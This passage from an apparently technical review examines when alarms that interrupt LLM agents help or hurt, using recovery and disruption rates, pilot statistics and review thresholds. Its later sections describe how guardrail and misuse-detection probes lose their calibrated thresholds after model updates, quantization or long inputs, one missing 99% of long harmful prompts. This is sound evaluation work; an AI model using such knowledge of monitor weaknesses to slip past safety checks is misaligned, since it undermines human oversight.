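Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. For Qwen on HotPotQA, undoing steps gave success rates of 51%, 43%, 51%, 54%, 52% and 48% at thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 57% without intervention. A high enough threshold must bring the rate back to 57%, because the critic then never triggers, but nothing in this range suggests a gain. The uneven rates suggest a lot of noise, as does the difference between the 51% at a threshold of 0.6 here and the 54.7% at the same threshold in the main experiment.

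Undoing random steps worked almost as well as undoing the steps the critic chose. When the system undid random steps as often as the critic would have, 49.0% of answers were correct, compared with 51.0% when the critic chose the steps in the same test. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent at all.

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what a perfect alarm could achieve by intervening only on questions that failed without intervention. This disrupts no successful runs, so the gain is the failure rate times the recovery rate (p·r), which was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Dividing these gains by the failure rates gives recovery rates of 18%, 16% and 11%, so more than four in five failing runs would still fail after a correct alarm.

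In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested perfect alarms on single answers. Five models from 2024 and early 2025 answered multiple-choice maths questions, were told whether each answer was right, and could then revise it. They corrected between 17% and 41% of their wrong answers. Ruling out the first choice and guessing among the other three would correct 33%, and two of the five models did much worse. Accuracy was still 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than when the models revised without being told, partly because they kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were correct.

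Instead of interrupting a run, a system can finish two runs and choose the better one. In the HotPotQA results, always choosing the better run would gain 11.0 points for Qwen and MiniMax and 6.7 for GLM, although the paper's text gives a range of 11 to 17. No real system chooses perfectly. When one run succeeded and the other failed, the critic's scores identified the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

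Vasudev and colleagues trace the disruptions to the first two steps, where the agent often already had the right answer. Asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man", Qwen correctly answered "gweilo" at once. After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead, which counted as wrong. In another case, it immediately had the right answer when asked which *Roseanne* star was in *Scream 2*, but the interventions led to a series of searches and it ran out of steps without submitting an answer. This kind of failure can account for MiniMax's losses, since the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% without intervention to 46.1% with it.

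Interventions after the first two steps can also do harm. When the system intervened only after step 5, Qwen got 53.0% of the HotPotQA questions right, 4 points below its result without intervention. On ALFWorld, undoing steps at any time raised its success rate from 5.8% to between 6.9% and 7.9%, but undoing only late steps lowered it to 4.3%. So a rule against early interventions may reduce the damage on questions that the agent can answer immediately, but it can remove the benefit on tasks where most runs fail from the start.

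The content of the warning also mattered. On HotPotQA, replacing the generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. With either warning, both agents succeeded less often than they did without intervention.

### What the break-even point can predict

The formula for the change in success is an accounting identity, so it is always correct on the tasks used to measure r and d. Success on those tasks rises exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions, but the formula doesn't show why one outnumbers the other. It makes a prediction only when a team applies the measured rates to new tasks, where the rates may be different.

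Qwen's break-even point was 53% on the 100 HotPotQA questions and 82% in a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld. If its failure rate on a third set of tasks were 70%, the intervention should help according to the first estimate and do harm according to the second. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) compares interventions on nine benchmarks with four models. It found that the same skill, a piece of reusable guidance for the agent, could add 66 points or 2 depending on the configuration.

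Vasudev and colleagues use d/r for both the ratio of the disruption rate to the recovery rate and the ratio of disruptions to recoveries, which makes the rates harder to apply. In the ALFWorld pilot, the disruption rate was 56% and the recovery rate was 12%, a ratio of 4.7. But the agent rarely succeeded without help, so there were fewer disruptions than recoveries, and the ratio of counts was below 1. The paper advises against intervening when d/r is above 1. If d/r is taken as the ratio of rates, this advice would have ruled out the intervention on ALFWorld, the only benchmark where it helped.

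The paper's combined counts for HotPotQA and GAIA don't fit its main results either. It lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, 66 and 31 for Qwen, and 61 and 62 for MiniMax. Those counts would mean gains of 14 points for GLM and 7 for Qwen, and almost no change for MiniMax, but MiniMax lost more than 25 points on both benchmarks. The paper also says MiniMax had 7.3 disruptions for every recovery, which matches neither these counts nor the rates calculated from them. The measured success rates are therefore much better evidence than the paper's explanation of why the agents differ.

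Chance also inflates r and d. After an intervention, the agent continues with new random choices, so some tasks would change outcome even if the intervention had no effect. If the best-of-two figures for Qwen come from two ordinary runs, 11% of questions failed in one run and succeeded in the other, and running the agent again would "recover" about 26% of its failures and "disrupt" about 19% of its successes. These random changes cancel out in the net result on average, but they make both rates overstate the intervention's effect.

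Vasudev and colleagues conclude that recovery and disruption rates depend mainly on the agent. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It compares monitors on 50 coding tasks, 15 of which the agent solved without help. HiSentinel, the monitor it introduces, intervened 242 times, recovering 8 tasks and disrupting 1. Another monitor, SWE-PRM, intervened 284 times, recovering 1 task and disrupting 6. With the 15 unaided successes as the baseline, the break-even failure rate is 23% for HiSentinel and 93% for SWE-PRM. The counts are small, but they suggest that better guidance can make frequent intervention worthwhile.

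### Alarms from the model's own uncertainty

The critic is a separate model that reads the agent's text, so its score isn't an uncertainty signal computed from the agent's own probabilities or activations. The argument still applies to such signals, because recoveries and disruptions depend on which runs the system interrupts and what happens after the interruption, whatever triggered the alarm.

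In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 signals computed from token probabilities. They recorded 1,864 runs by two open models with 31 and 35 billion parameters. They then went back to every step except the last, intervened with each of four methods, and let the agent finish. The methods included asking the agent to reflect and having a stronger model write the next action. This produced about 82,000 continuations, including many that no alarm would have triggered.

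On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, a classifier that combined the signals detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. As in the experiments with the critic, interrupting successful runs did harm. Intervening at a random step lowered their scores with all four methods, on average by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen.

A signal that predicts failure well also may not show where to intervene. Li and colleagues ranked the signals by how well they detected failing runs and by how well they identified the steps where intervening helped. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, had an AUROC of only 0.44 for detecting Qwen's failures, but was the most consistent guide to where intervening helped. It was still a weak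 guide, with a median rank correlation of 0.15 between the signal and the benefit of one of the methods.

A correct alarm can also trigger the wrong action. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted probability of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. In many of those runs the task would have failed even after a handover, so the alarm was correct but handing over was a waste. Rescaling the failure score can't separate the cases where handing over is best from those where quitting is best.

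Whether to intervene depends on the expected result after intervening minus the expected result after continuing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this difference the intervention advantage and points out that two runs with the same risk can have different advantages, for instance if only one run's mistake can be undone.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of predictor on the same features, once to predict failure and once to predict the value of handing over. Predicting the value of handing over instead of failure reduced the average loss, compared with the best available action, from 0.513 to 0.094 on their utility scale. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when called, a controller trained on the outcomes of each action handed over 35% of tasks and completed 45%, while a controller that used the risk of failure handed over 48% and completed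 37%.

Li and colleagues used a similar approach with uncertainty signals. They trained their monitor on measured outcomes to predict where intervening was likely to help, and set its threshold to limit the share of successful runs it could interrupt. The monitor improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, model and timing, by 7.8 points on average. Without two gains for Qwen on ALFWorld, of 18.6 and 25.9 points, the average was 4.9. Uncertainty signals can therefore improve task results, but in this case the team first had to try interventions at many points and record the outcomes.

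Limiting the number of interventions may account for part of such gains. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a controller without a stopping rule intervened at a rate of 93% and lowered the overall score by 0.07. With the rule, it intervened at a rate of 23% and raised the score by 0.03. The results don't show that the controller's learned choice of actions did better than a fixed schedule that intervened about as often.

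### Inserting doubt into the reasoning

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) measured gains and losses separately for wrong and correct steps. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved maths problems and stated their confidence after every step. The stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors. It averaged at least 95% at the first wrong step, and its AUROC for telling wrong steps from correct ones at the same position was between 0.50 and 0.56.

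Theron then cut off each solution after its first wrong step, inserted a confidence tag of either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. The 10% tag gave no hint of what the error was. For comparison, he did the same after correct steps at similar positions in error-free solutions. He also repeated the experiment with an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence was below 50%. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer with the 10% tag minus the percentage with the 95% tag.

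| Model | Gain on wrong steps | Loss on correct steps | Break-even | Gain, with instruction | Loss, with instruction | Break-even, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |

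The break-even point here is the share of flagged steps that must be wrong for the tag to help. It is the loss divided by the sum of gain and loss, as before, but calculated for flagged steps instead of tasks. With the instruction, a monitor that is right about half of the steps it flags would help Qwen and Phi-4 but harm Llama and Mistral. Llama, for example, would do worse because doubt led it to look for errors whether or not there were any. It started to backtrack in 92% of continuations after a correct step.

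The figures for Phi-4 come from only 25 wrong steps and 18 correct ones, so its loss with the instruction could be due to chance. The comparison with a 95% tag also overstates the intervention's benefit for some models, because the alternative in practice is to keep the model's own confidence. Without the instruction, the 10% tag gained 7.4 points over Llama's own tags and 1.8 over Mistral's. If correct steps did as well with the model's own tags as with the 95% tag, the break-even points would rise to about 64% for Llama and 81% for Mistral.

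Theron also estimates the loss from false alarms over a whole solution. If each correct step has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, five correct steps have a 22.6% chance of triggering at least one. He counts this as a loss of 22.6 points, which is too pessimistic because most solutions still succeed after a false alarm. With Llama's loss of 13 points per alarm, the expected loss would be about 3 points.

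### Checks that leave correct work alone

An intervention that never changes a correct output has a disruption rate of zero. For example, a system might run tests on finished code and keep the code if they pass, or hold an answer until a person approves it. If the check leaves correct outputs untouched, false alarms waste only time and money, and the cost rule is enough to set the threshold.

In practice a check can still do harm. Tests sometimes fail on correct code, and a reviewer can change a right answer to a wrong one. Checks may also use up an agent's limited number of steps, or delay an answer until it is no longer useful. A team should measure the disruption rate even for a check that looks harmless.

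Waiting until a run has finished can also make intervention safer. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's uncertainty in the middle of a run predicted failure poorly, but its confidence at the end predicted it much better. Flagging runs with final confidence below 0.8 caught only 46% of failures, but 95% of the flagged runs had failed. Raising the threshold to 0.9 caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. For both models and all three benchmarks, restarting runs that ended with low confidence gave higher accuracy than interrupting runs midway, with a similar number of steps. A restart can still replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but only 5% to 12% of the runs restarted at these thresholds would have been correct.

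## How is an intervention tested on the task before deployment?

Because the signal alone can't show whether an intervention will do more good than harm, a team has to measure this on tasks from its own application, with the threshold and the intervention it plans to use. The test has six steps:

1. Choose the task-level metric and the acceptable harm before seeing any results. For an agent that handles support requests, the metric might be the share of requests resolved correctly. The limit might be that the intervention spoils at most 5% of the requests the agent would have resolved by itself.
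2. Set the threshold on one set of tasks, then freeze it, along with details such as the wording of warnings and the maximum number of interventions.
3. Run fresh tasks with and without the intervention. Use the same model version, prompts, tools and step limit in both conditions, and alternate between them so that a change to a website or a hosted model affects both.
4. Count the recoveries and the disruptions.
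5. Try simple alternatives on the same tasks, such as random alarms at the same rate, an alarm at a fixed step, or two complete runs with a choice between them.
6. Decide whether to deploy the intervention, test it on more tasks or leave it switched off.

If the system only decides whether to release a finished answer, the agent can do each task once, and the team can work out the result of any threshold from the saved answers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't work when the intervention changes what the agent does next. Undoing a step, for example, leads to actions that aren't in the saved run, so the team has to run the tasks again.

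### A pilot with 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend piloting an intervention on 50 to 100 tasks and deploying it only if the failure rate exceeds the break-even point by a safety margin. They ran such a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks before their full test on 202. Without intervention, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. When the system undid steps that the critic flagged, the recovery rate r was about 12% and the disruption rate d about 56%, which put the break-even point at 82%. Because the failure rate was above 82%, they predicted that the intervention would help. With the unrounded success rate of 10.7%, the gain is 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

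They report that success rate as 10.7% ± 1.9%, which fits three runs of the 50 tasks with 6, 6 and 4 successes. The full experiments also used three random seeds. If the pilot did the same, the published rates match these counts exactly:

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without intervention | 118 | 16 |
| Succeeds without intervention | 9 | 7 |

The 56% disruption rate is therefore estimated from 16 successes, about five per run, and some of them are probably the same easy tasks in different runs. Even if all 16 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for d would be 30% to 80%. With a single run and 3 disruptions among 5 successes, it would be 15% to 95%.

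An exact paired test can check whether the gain could be due to chance, using only the tasks whose outcome changed. If the intervention made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would then have a probability of 0.23, so the pilot by itself didn't show that the intervention helped.

Undoing steps raised the success rate in the full test, but by less than predicted. With the test's failure rate of 94.2% and the pilot's values of r and d, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points. The actual gain was 2.1 points with the critic's raw scores and 1.1 with rescaled ones. Even with raw scores, only 7.9% of tasks succeeded, so undoing steps can have rescued at most 8.4% of the failures. The recovery rate must therefore have been lower than in the pilot.

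Undoing steps produced the largest gain in the pilot, but adding a warning produced the largest gain in the full test.

### What a small pilot can rule out

Suppose a pilot produces 3 recoveries and 1 disruption. An exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.63, so this three-to-one ratio is weak evidence that the intervention helps. Even if every change is a recovery, it takes at least six for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

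Disruptions are just as hard to rule out. If an agent succeeds on 25 tasks without the intervention and on the same 25 with it, the true disruption rate could still be as high as 11%, using a one-sided 95% bound. By the same calculation as for error limits, showing that the rate is at most 5% takes 59 tasks that the agent completes both with and without the intervention, with no disruptions. An agent that completes 57% of its tasks needs to attempt about 100 to get 59 successes, and one that completes 11%, like Qwen in the pilot, needs about 550.

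A test may need to be even larger to confirm a gain. If the ALFWorld pilot's rates were exactly right, the intervention would rescue 10.7% of all tasks and spoil 6%, and a team would need about 600 tasks to have an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05.

A pilot of 50 tasks is enough to detect serious harm. On HotPotQA, the interventions lowered MiniMax's success rate by about 26 points, which would be a net loss of 13 tasks in a pilot of that size. If that loss came from 15 disruptions and 2 recoveries, the p-value would be 0.002. A small pilot can therefore give a team good reason not to use an intervention, but it will rarely provide enough evidence to support deploying one.

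### Changes that would have happened anyway

As mentioned earlier, some tasks change outcome from one run to the next even without an intervention, which inflates both rates. Vasudev and colleagues publish the result of every run, which shows how much this can matter. Here are GLM-4.7's success rates on 30 GAIA questions, without intervention and with a warning triggered by the critic's rescaled scores:

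| Seed | Without intervention | With warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 0 |
| 123 | 43.3% | 23.3% | −20.0 points |
| 456 | 23.3% | 33.3% | +10.0 points |

A team that ran the questions once could have concluded that the warning helped, hurt or made no difference. The average difference is −3.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 30 questions.

To measure this variation, a team can run the agent twice without the intervention and count recoveries and disruptions as if the second run had included it. Suppose an agent always completes 60 out of 100 tasks, never completes 20, and completes each of the other 20 half of the time. On average, 5 tasks will fail in the first run and succeed in the second, and 5 will do the reverse. With 30 failures and 70 successes in the first run, the apparent recovery rate is 17% and the apparent disruption rate is 7%. The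 break-even point is then 30%, the same as the failure rate. The two match on average whenever an intervention has no effect, because recoveries and disruptions balance.

If a test of the intervention on these tasks found 6 recoveries and 5 disruptions, the team would have no evidence that the intervention had any effect. It could get a better estimate by running each task several times in each condition and comparing the task's success rates. A task that goes from 2 successes in 10 runs to 7 in 10 has probably benefited, whereas a single failure followed by a single success is only weak evidence of a benefit.

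Running each of 50 tasks ten times makes the result for each task more precise, but still covers only 50 situations. Chatrath and colleagues therefore keep all runs of a task together when they calculate confidence bounds. If several tasks concern the same patient or customer, their runs should stay together too.

The team can also reduce the noise by using the same run for both conditions until the first alarm. It saves the agent's state at that point, then continues the run once with the intervention and once without. Tasks without an alarm have the same outcome in both conditions, so they can't add spurious recoveries or disruptions.

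### Setting a threshold by counting spoiled answers

*SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shares runs in this way and uses the number of spoiled answers to choose a threshold. Its system pauses a reasoning model about every 256 tokens and sends a second model, Jev, a yes-or-no question about the text so far. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability instead of a written answer. Like the critic's score, this probability isn't strictly an uncertainty signal.

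One monitor looks for reasoning that has reached an answer and keeps checking it without a specific concern. The other looks for reasoning that identifies a contradiction or a lack of necessary information in the question but still tries to answer it.

The system converts each probability to log-odds and adds it to a cumulative sum (CUSUM). When the sum first becomes positive, the system inserts a reminder into the reasoning and resets the sum. If the sum then reaches the threshold h, the system ends the reasoning and makes the model either write its final answer or reply that it doesn't know.

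To choose h, Qian and colleagues count the calibration questions that the model handles correctly by itself but wrongly with the intervention. If L(h) is this number, they choose the smallest h for which

L(h) ≤ (lowest L among all candidates) + δ

A smaller threshold h makes the takeover happen sooner and saves more computation. The tolerance δ is the number of additional spoiled answers that is acceptable in return. The experiments set δ to zero and tested 12 candidate values of h from 0.25 to 12. One run with reminders per question was enough to work out what each threshold would have done, because a takeover ends the reasoning.

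They set a separate threshold for each combination of Jev, reasoning model and monitor, using 200 questions each time:

| Monitor | Reasoning model | Threshold | Takeovers | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated checking | Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 161 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeated checking | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.5 | 70 | 3 | 2 |
| Unanswerable questions | Qwen3-8B | 4 | 30 | 18 | 3 |
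| Unanswerable questions | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3 | 38 | 31 | 1 |

The same Jev and the same reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, ended up with thresholds of 0.25 and 4. After a reminder, a single probability of 0.56 is enough to reach the 0.25 threshold. Reaching the threshold of 4 takes a single probability of 0.98 or several lower probabilities in a row.

These choices depend on very few questions, since one more spoiled answer could have ruled out the selected threshold. Some of the changes may also be due to chance. The rule ignores recoveries, so it would choose a threshold that spoiled one answer and rescued none over one that spoiled two and rescued thirty. It always returns a threshold, even if all of them do more harm than good. A team that uses it should therefore separately compare the result with no intervention and set an absolute limit on spoiled answers.

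On new questions, the monitor for repeated checking reduced token use by 36% for Qwen and 16% for Llama. Average accuracy rose by 0.3 and 0.4 points, but with one run per question, these gains could easily be chance. The token savings don't account for the calls to Jev.

The monitor for unanswerable questions had larger benefits and larger drawbacks. With it, Qwen declined to answer 87.2% of the unanswerable questions, up from 70.5%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 88.7% to 84.9%. Llama declined 59.4% of the unanswerable questions, up from 38.2%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 82.4% to 80.7%. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, which is probably much more than in most applications. If all errors count equally, the monitor helps Qwen only when more than 19% of questions are unanswerable (3.8 / (3.8 + 16.7)). For Llama, the figure is 7%.

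In one failed case, Llama made an arithmetic mistake while working out the eighth term of a sequence. Jev correctly judged that Llama had an answer and was checking it again, so the system took over and ended the reasoning, and Llama's wrong answer became final. Without the takeover, the next check would have found the mistake, and Llama would have given the right answer.

Qian and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative that takes over without a reminder. On part of the test set, it did about as well as the original method on unanswerable questions. For repeated checking, it saved 22% of Qwen's tokens, compared with 42% for the original, but accuracy was 1.6 points higher.

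### Robot alarms compared with doing nothing

If a robot has to start again whenever an alarm goes off, a false alarm can do more harm than a missed failure. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from both kinds of error for two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅, which turn camera images and instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. It tested alarms including a count of steps without progress, the disagreement between several sampled actions, and classifiers applied to the model's internal activations.

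They saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps, so that they could return to any of these points and try two responses from exactly the same situation. Either the model carried on, or the arm paused, let go of any object it was holding and backed away before the model continued. They tried each response at least four times per point with small random disturbances, giving 128,340 continuations from 1,562 runs.

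OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 runs on LIBERO-Plus, a set of tasks with altered conditions. In 14 of those runs, carrying on from at least one saved point had an estimated chance of success of 50% or more. With the recovery movement, this was true of 33 runs. But when noise was added to the model's movements to weaken it, the recovery movement lowered the number from 50 to 43 of 51 failed runs. Whether an alarm is useful can therefore depend on what the robot does next.

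They also calculated whether stopping the robot and starting again was worthwhile. They measured cost in resets and gave each step a small cost, chosen so that a typical successful run costs 0.1 resets. All failed runs lasted until the 220-step limit, so stopping one early saves the remaining steps.

For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, 13.7% of runs failed. The alarm for lack of progress caught 88% of these, on average 87 steps before the limit, which saved about 0.09 resets each. It also went off in 7.25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Each of these false alarms cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to reset and do the task again. The average saving and loss per run are therefore

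saving: 0.137 × 0.88 × 0.09 = 0.011 resets

loss: 0.863 × 0.0725 × 1.24 = 0.078 resets

To break even, the alarm would need a false alarm rate of about 1%. The threshold had been set for a rate of 5%, so the alarm would have increased the total number of resets even if it had met that target. It added 0.084 resets per completed task to a baseline of 0.297, an increase of 28%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the model and on when the false alarms occurred.

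The alarms did much better on standard metrics than on cost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues evaluated 15 combinations of alarm and test setting with five measures of detection and timing, three of which were versions of AUROC. The alarms passed 61 of these 75 evaluations. On cost, none of the 15 combinations was clearly lower than never intervening, and only 5 were clearly lower than random alarms at the same rate.

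Beating random alarms was a weak test, because even a version of the lack-of-progress alarm deliberately reversed to treat progress as a sign of trouble beat them in all four settings. A rule that stopped every unfinished run at step 168 was harder to beat. It cost about the same as never intervening and much less than the real alarm.

They also tried choosing each threshold to minimise cost on a separate set of runs, instead of aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. In five of eight cases, the chosen threshold never triggered the alarm on the test runs, which was effectively the same as not deploying it.

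The detection metrics looked good partly because of how the simulated runs ended. Every failed run lasted until the time limit, so the number of steps alone distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 1. When only the early part of each run was counted, the lack-of-progress alarm's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. The 75 verdicts come from related metrics and overlapping sets of runs, so they aren't 75 independent tests.

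The costs are also assumptions. The lack-of-progress alarm still produced a net loss at every assumed cost of a typical run from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, but the calculation leaves out damage. If stopping a real robot kept it from breaking something expensive, a few false alarms could be well worth it. An alarm is also more valuable when failures are more frequent. In a setting where the weakened model failed 34% of runs, one of the classifiers reduced the cost per completed task by 0.043 resets.

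### Testing an agent together with its reviewers

When the intervention is human review, the result depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. Chatrath and colleagues therefore test the agent and reviewers as one system, using a framework called READY. In their example, an audit of medical records, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states its confidence. If the confidence is below the threshold, a clinician reviews the case.

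Let c be the coverage, a the share of accepted answers that are correct, and m the share of reviewed cases that end with a correct answer. The reliability of the whole system is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·m

They divided 750 cases into two halves. On one half, they looked for the threshold with the least review that gave a reliability of at least 81%. The actual target was 76%, and the extra 5 points were a safety margin. They then froze the threshold, applied it to the other half, and calculated a 95% lower bound on reliability. An agent qualifies only if that bound is at least 76%. These are 4 of their 16 agents:

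| Agent | Accuracy without review | AUROC | Cases reviewed | Reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its confidence is worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

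The confidence score doesn't have to be calibrated, because the threshold is set from observed results, as in Phillips and colleagues' method. If an agent is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, those results will reflect the 70%. However, answers with higher confidence should be correct more often. If they aren't, the system will need more review, but the test on the second half still guards against accepting an unsafe threshold.

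A model that uses few distinct confidence scores also leaves few thresholds to choose from. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five, and the only threshold that met the target on the first half sent every case to the clinicians for review. The model therefore qualified only in a formal sense.

Comparing the signal with random review shows how much it contributes. Under the same assumption about reviewers, random review would have to cover about 49% of Sonnet 5's cases and 48% of GPT-5.4's to reach 81% reliability. Using stated confidence therefore reduces the share of cases reviewed by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 8 for GPT-5.4.

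Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that clinicians succeed on 90% of the reviewed cases (m = 90%). This is optimistic if low-confidence cases are also hard for people, so they report the lowest m at which each agent would still qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. Before relying on such a result, a team should have its reviewers work through a sample of the escalated cases and use a lower bound on their success rate. The published lower bounds also treat the share of cases sent for review as fixed, though this makes little difference when accepted and reviewed cases have similar success rates.

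GLM-5.2 needed the least review and its measured reliability was above 76%, but it didn't qualify because its lower bound was only 72.5%. Even reviewers who never made a mistake wouldn't change that, because they see 10.9% of the cases and would add only about one point. A stricter threshold might pass, but the team has already seen the results on these cases, so it would have to test the threshold on new ones.

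## What must be checked again once the system is in use?

Tests before launch cover one model version, one prompt and one mix of users. If any of these changes, the threshold can fail for the same three reasons as a threshold moved to another task. The table shows which reasons to expect for each change. The entries for prompts and users rest mostly on reasoning, because few studies have directly tested the effects of these changes.

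| Change | Base error rate | Score scale | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Usually moves | Often moves, sometimes a lot | Can fall, especially for activation probes after fine-tuning |
| New prompt | Usually moves | Often moves | Can move |
| Compression | Rises slightly | Moves, by an amount that depends on the model | Rarely falls much |
| New users | Usually moves | Moves if their questions differ in style | Can move |
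| Longer inputs | Often rises | Often moves | Can fall |

### New and compressed models

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how a fixed threshold performs when the model changes. Their probes flag harmful requests, not likely errors, but like many uncertainty signals, they read the model's activations. For each of 16 updates between public models, Shire and Kim trained a probe on the old model and set its threshold to trigger on 1% of harmless requests. They then applied the probe and threshold, unchanged, to the new model. They tested two of the updates a second time on other data, for a total of 18 cases.

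The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. It rose from 1.0% to 15.1% between the base version of Mistral-7B and the instruction-tuned version. It fell to about a twentieth of its old value between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model, but the share of harmful requests caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so a team that rechecked only AUROC would have approved all 18.

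Most of this was a shift in the scale of the scores. In the second group of updates, changes in the average and spread of the harmless requests' scores accounted for the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons. Some updates also changed the text that surrounds each request, and Shire and Kim didn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new weights.

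Running 1,000 stored harmless requests through the new model and resetting the threshold from those scores brought the false alarm rate back to about 1% without new labels. Resetting an uncertainty threshold takes more work because the new model may give different answers, so the old correctness labels can't be reused the way the stored harmless requests can. The new model has to answer the stored calibration questions, and the team has to label those answers, by hand or with an answer key.

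Fine-tuning can also weaken discrimination. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of safety probe on two small open models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the models still contained the information, but the old probes no longer extracted it correctly.

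Duan repaired all 111 affected cases without labels by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones. A case counted as repaired if it regained at least half of the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. But this mapping doesn't repair the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two mappings of this kind, and the false alarm rate at the old threshold was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one mapping and in 13 of 27 with the other.

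Quantization can change the effect of thresholds on output probabilities, even if it barely affects probes. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit compression lowered models' confidence in the right answers, particularly on inputs where they were already uncertain. In tests by Salem and colleagues, 4-bit versions of three models lost 2.8 to 3.7 points of accuracy on ARC. The accepted-error rate stayed below the 10% limit, but coverage changed, most for Gemma, whose uncertainty scores rose. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) warns that the shift can go in either direction, so a compressed model may answer when it should defer, or withhold useful answers.

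### New prompts and new users

A new prompt can change accuracy as much as a new model does. In Alsamarneh and Alhussein's network study, for example, the command template roughly tripled the share of correct commands. Even a request for shorter answers can shift an uncertainty signal averaged over tokens.

New users mainly change the base error rate, because they ask different questions. The rate can therefore change without any change to the system. For example, a tax assistant may get harder questions in the week before a filing deadline.

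### Longer inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built small classifiers, called probes, that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes detect misuse, not uncertainty, but their thresholds can fail in the same way as uncertainty thresholds can. The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts, but the test included prompts of up to about a million tokens, which the team made by adding code repositories to short requests.

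The team chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation prompts. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed harmful requests 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. A rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as a rise of ten points in missed requests. An earlier version gave missed requests a weight of 1. For the probe selected for further experiments, raising that weight to 5 cut misses on short prompts from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. The validation prompts were all short, so long prompts did not affect the thresholds.

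| How the probe combines tokens | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
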